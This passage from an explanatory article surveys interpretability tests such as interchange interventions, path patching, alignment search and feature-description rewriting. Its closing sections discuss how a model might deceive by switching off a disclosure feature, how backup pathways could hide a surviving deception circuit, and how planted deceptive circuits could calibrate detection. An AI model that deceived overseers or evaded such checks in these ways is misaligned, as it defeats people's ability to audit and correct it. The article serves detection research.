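| Base (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 (false) |
| Source (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 (false) |
| Base with the source's c XOR d | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |

If the two-step account is right, the output should turn true, because the second layer now receives two positive results. If the one-step account is right, the output should stay false, because a, b, c and d have not changed. In the original network, the second layer computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the output turns true. Neither input gives a true answer by itself, so the network can't have copied its answer from the source.

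Researchers usually try many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which an account predicts the network's output correctly. This network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 combinations of base and source. The two-step account is right about all of them. The one-step account is right about 192, or 75%, because the swap changes the answer only when a and b differ in the base and the base and source have different values of c XOR d. All 192 are cases where the two accounts make the same prediction, and the one-step account is wrong in the 64 cases where they differ.

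A match can also hold for only some inputs. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports swaps in BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The researchers searched for groups of examples on which the model followed their proposed algorithm, and found four large groups of 37 to 98 examples each. The search selected examples on which the swaps worked, so the result shows that the algorithm fits parts of the data but doesn't show how often it would fit new examples.

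### Cutting the link between two layers

The swap shows that the first layer's result affects the output, but not by which route, since any later layer can read that result from the residual stream. Path patching, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, changes the signal that one component receives from another and leaves the signal unchanged for all other components:

effect of the link = score in the normal run − score with that signal replaced

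For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the two values in each pair differ, and the XOR network outputs 1. Suppose a researcher replaces the first layer's results with zeros, but only where the second layer reads them. The second layer then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and the link has an effect of 1. The first layer's results are still in the stream, so the output must have changed because the second layer didn't receive them. If the two layers had worked separately from the original inputs, cutting the link would have made no difference.

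The cross-layer transcoder left out this dependence. But cutting a link does not show what the second layer does with the signal. The layer may turn it into something new, as in the XOR network, or only strengthen it, as when several layers repeat the same information about Copenhagen. To tell these cases apart, researchers also have to compare what the two layers write.

### Looking in the right place

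The XOR network's intermediate results are easy to find because its designers gave each one its own neurons. In a trained network, researchers have to search for them, and a swap in the wrong place can fail even when the account is correct. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that checks whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It has two hidden units:

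h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The answer is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. She runs the network on the base input (0, 1) but replaces h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1), expecting the answer to become true. The answer stays false because the sum is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. She might conclude that the network does not store p and q separately. But rotating the two hidden values by 20 degrees recovers p and q exactly, and swapping the recovered p makes the answer true.

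Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation that makes the swaps match a proposed algorithm as often as possible. They tried it on a network trained to judge whether (w = x) = (y = z), a task much like the one with two XORs. The method found a rotation for which every swap matched the two-step account, so this network had learned on its own a structure like the one researchers had built into the XOR network.

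### Replacing features by their descriptions

These tests concern features and connections, but people usually rely on a written description of what each feature does. The description can be wrong even if the feature is real. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature signaled that a sum ends in 5. They then checked it on every sum of two numbers below 100 and found that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

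In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether such descriptions contain enough information to run part of a network. They trained a transcoder on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature. Given each description and a piece of text, another language model, Llama 3 8B, predicted how active the feature would be on the text's last token. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token.

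Even with its real activities, the transcoder reduced Pythia's performance to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data. With predicted activities for all the features, performance fell to that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data, about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero.

The main problem was that the descriptions were not specific enough. Only 32 of the transcoder's 32,768 features are active at a time. Even if the predictions ruled out 99% of inactive features, they would wrongly activate about 327, ten times as many as are active. In practice they ruled out only about 80%, which would leave more than 6,500 false activations. The team therefore adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This removed many false activations, but also some correct ones.

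The result shows that a description can seem accurate on a feature's strongest examples and still be far too vague to replace the feature. It does not show that the features are wrong, because the experiment kept the transcoder's decoder patterns and tested only the descriptions of when each feature is active. A more capable model might also make better predictions from the same descriptions.

Small, readable circuits can also fail to reproduce much of the behaviour they are meant to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits of sparse autoencoder features that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone preserved the full behaviour.

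### Several accounts can pass one test

A successful swap supports an account only if the researchers did not have too much freedom in finding it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that researchers can match almost any network to any algorithm if they may use translations of any complexity between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. The team then used complex translations on language models whose weights were still random, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with two names, such as Mary and John, although these models can't do the task.

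Restricting the search to rotations avoids this result, but requires assuming that networks store information in a form that a rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how complex a translation should be. Running the same search on an untrained network at least shows how much of a high score comes from the search itself.

Two accounts can also both pass every swap when the swaps use a simple rotation. In their second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that compares sentences differing in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". All their swaps fitted the account that the model stores whether the first word implies the second. But the team could also split the same activity into separate representations of the two words. Moving both words from one input to another also moves the relation between them, so the original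 swaps would give the same results under either account. In the network trained on (w = x) = (y = z), the team could not split the stored results this way.

The XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had the same problem, and so do networks trained on mathematical groups. Barez and colleagues recount how a third team showed that the matrix and subset explanations of the group networks were both incomplete, and proposed one that covers both. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat even a carefully tested mechanism as the best current explanation, not the only possible one.

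### Unnatural states and backup components

An intervention can produce activity that no real input would cause, particularly when researchers set components to zero or to negative values. The network may then fail because the activity is unusual, rather than because it lacks the information the component normally carries. Interchange interventions reduce this risk because every value they insert occurs on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may make them a more natural choice for neural networks.

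The combination of values can still be unnatural. After the swap in the XOR network, c and d are equal in the residual stream, but the first layer's result is the one it gives when they differ. This is harmless in the XOR network because the second layer ignores c and d, but in a large network some other component might respond to the contradiction. This is less likely when the base and source differ as little as possible.

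Backup components cause the opposite error, in which an important component appears to do nothing. Suppose component P normally supplies an answer, and component Q becomes active only when P is missing:

Q = ReLU(1 − P)

answer = P + Q

When P is 1, Q is 0 and the answer is 1. If a researcher ablates P, Q rises to 1 and the answer doesn't change, even though P normally produces it. If she also holds Q at its usual value of 0, the answer falls to 0, which shows the effect of P.

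A test of how the network normally gets its answer should hold the backup fixed, but someone who plans to remove a harmful mechanism needs to let the rest of the network respond. Barez and colleagues describe the danger of reporting that a deceptive circuit is gone when a backup pathway has taken over.

### When a surrogate shows no such mechanism

All these tests start with a mechanism that researchers have already found. If researchers look for a deception circuit in a surrogate and find none, they have nothing to change in the original. Barez and colleagues argue that such a search shows only that the researchers did not find the circuit in the surrogate, since the original may work differently.

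Inactive features can hide part of a computation, as can a transcoder's error terms and fixed attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that features for familiar names switch them off. When the model wrongly attempts an answer, the important fact may be that the features for being unable to answer are inactive, but an attribution graph normally shows only active features. The team found this circuit by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A model might similarly deceive by switching off a feature that would otherwise make it disclose something, and someone who did not know which prompts to compare could easily miss it.

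Attribution methods can overlook important parts of a network even when no surrogate is used. *FlyHack* listed the 20 connections with the largest real effects for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour. Of these 400 connections, one method left 127 out of its top 40 for the relevant combination, and the other left out 72. About half of the missed connections were inhibitory, meaning they reduce activity.

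How reassuring an unsuccessful search should be depends on how often it would succeed if the mechanism were there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a deception circuit, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 80% of such circuits, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If it finds only 30%, the chance falls to just 7%.

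Researchers could estimate this success rate by planting deception circuits in some copies of the original, fitting a new surrogate to every copy, and having a team search without knowing which copies have a planted circuit. If the team found all of 50 planted circuits, it could be 95% confident that the method misses no more than about 6% of circuits like them. Circuits that develop in ordinary training may be harder to find, so this estimate would probably be optimistic.

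Searching the original network's activations would add evidence that does not depend on the surrogate. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used activations to detect hidden deceptive behaviour in models trained to misbehave in certain situations. These behaviours were also planted, so the same caution applies.

Researchers could also try to explain the model's honest answers completely enough to leave little room for another mechanism. They would identify the circuit that produces those answers, replace activity in the rest of the original network with values from other inputs, and check whether the answers stay the same. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so current circuits leave a large share unexplained. Even a complete explanation would cover only the tested inputs, and a deceptive mechanism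 might activate only in rare situations.

Better surrogates would also help. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a way to train a network so that swaps inside it have the same effects as swaps in a chosen algorithm. Barez and colleagues suggest using this approach to make surrogates respond to interventions as the original does. Researchers would have to test such a surrogate on kinds of swaps not used in training, since training would already have rewarded agreement on the others. Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much a surrogate's internal steps can differ from the original's when the two match to a given degree.

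Until such a limit exists, they advise stating exactly what a search covered. For example, researchers might report finding no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, so readers know that the search did not cover the other 90%.
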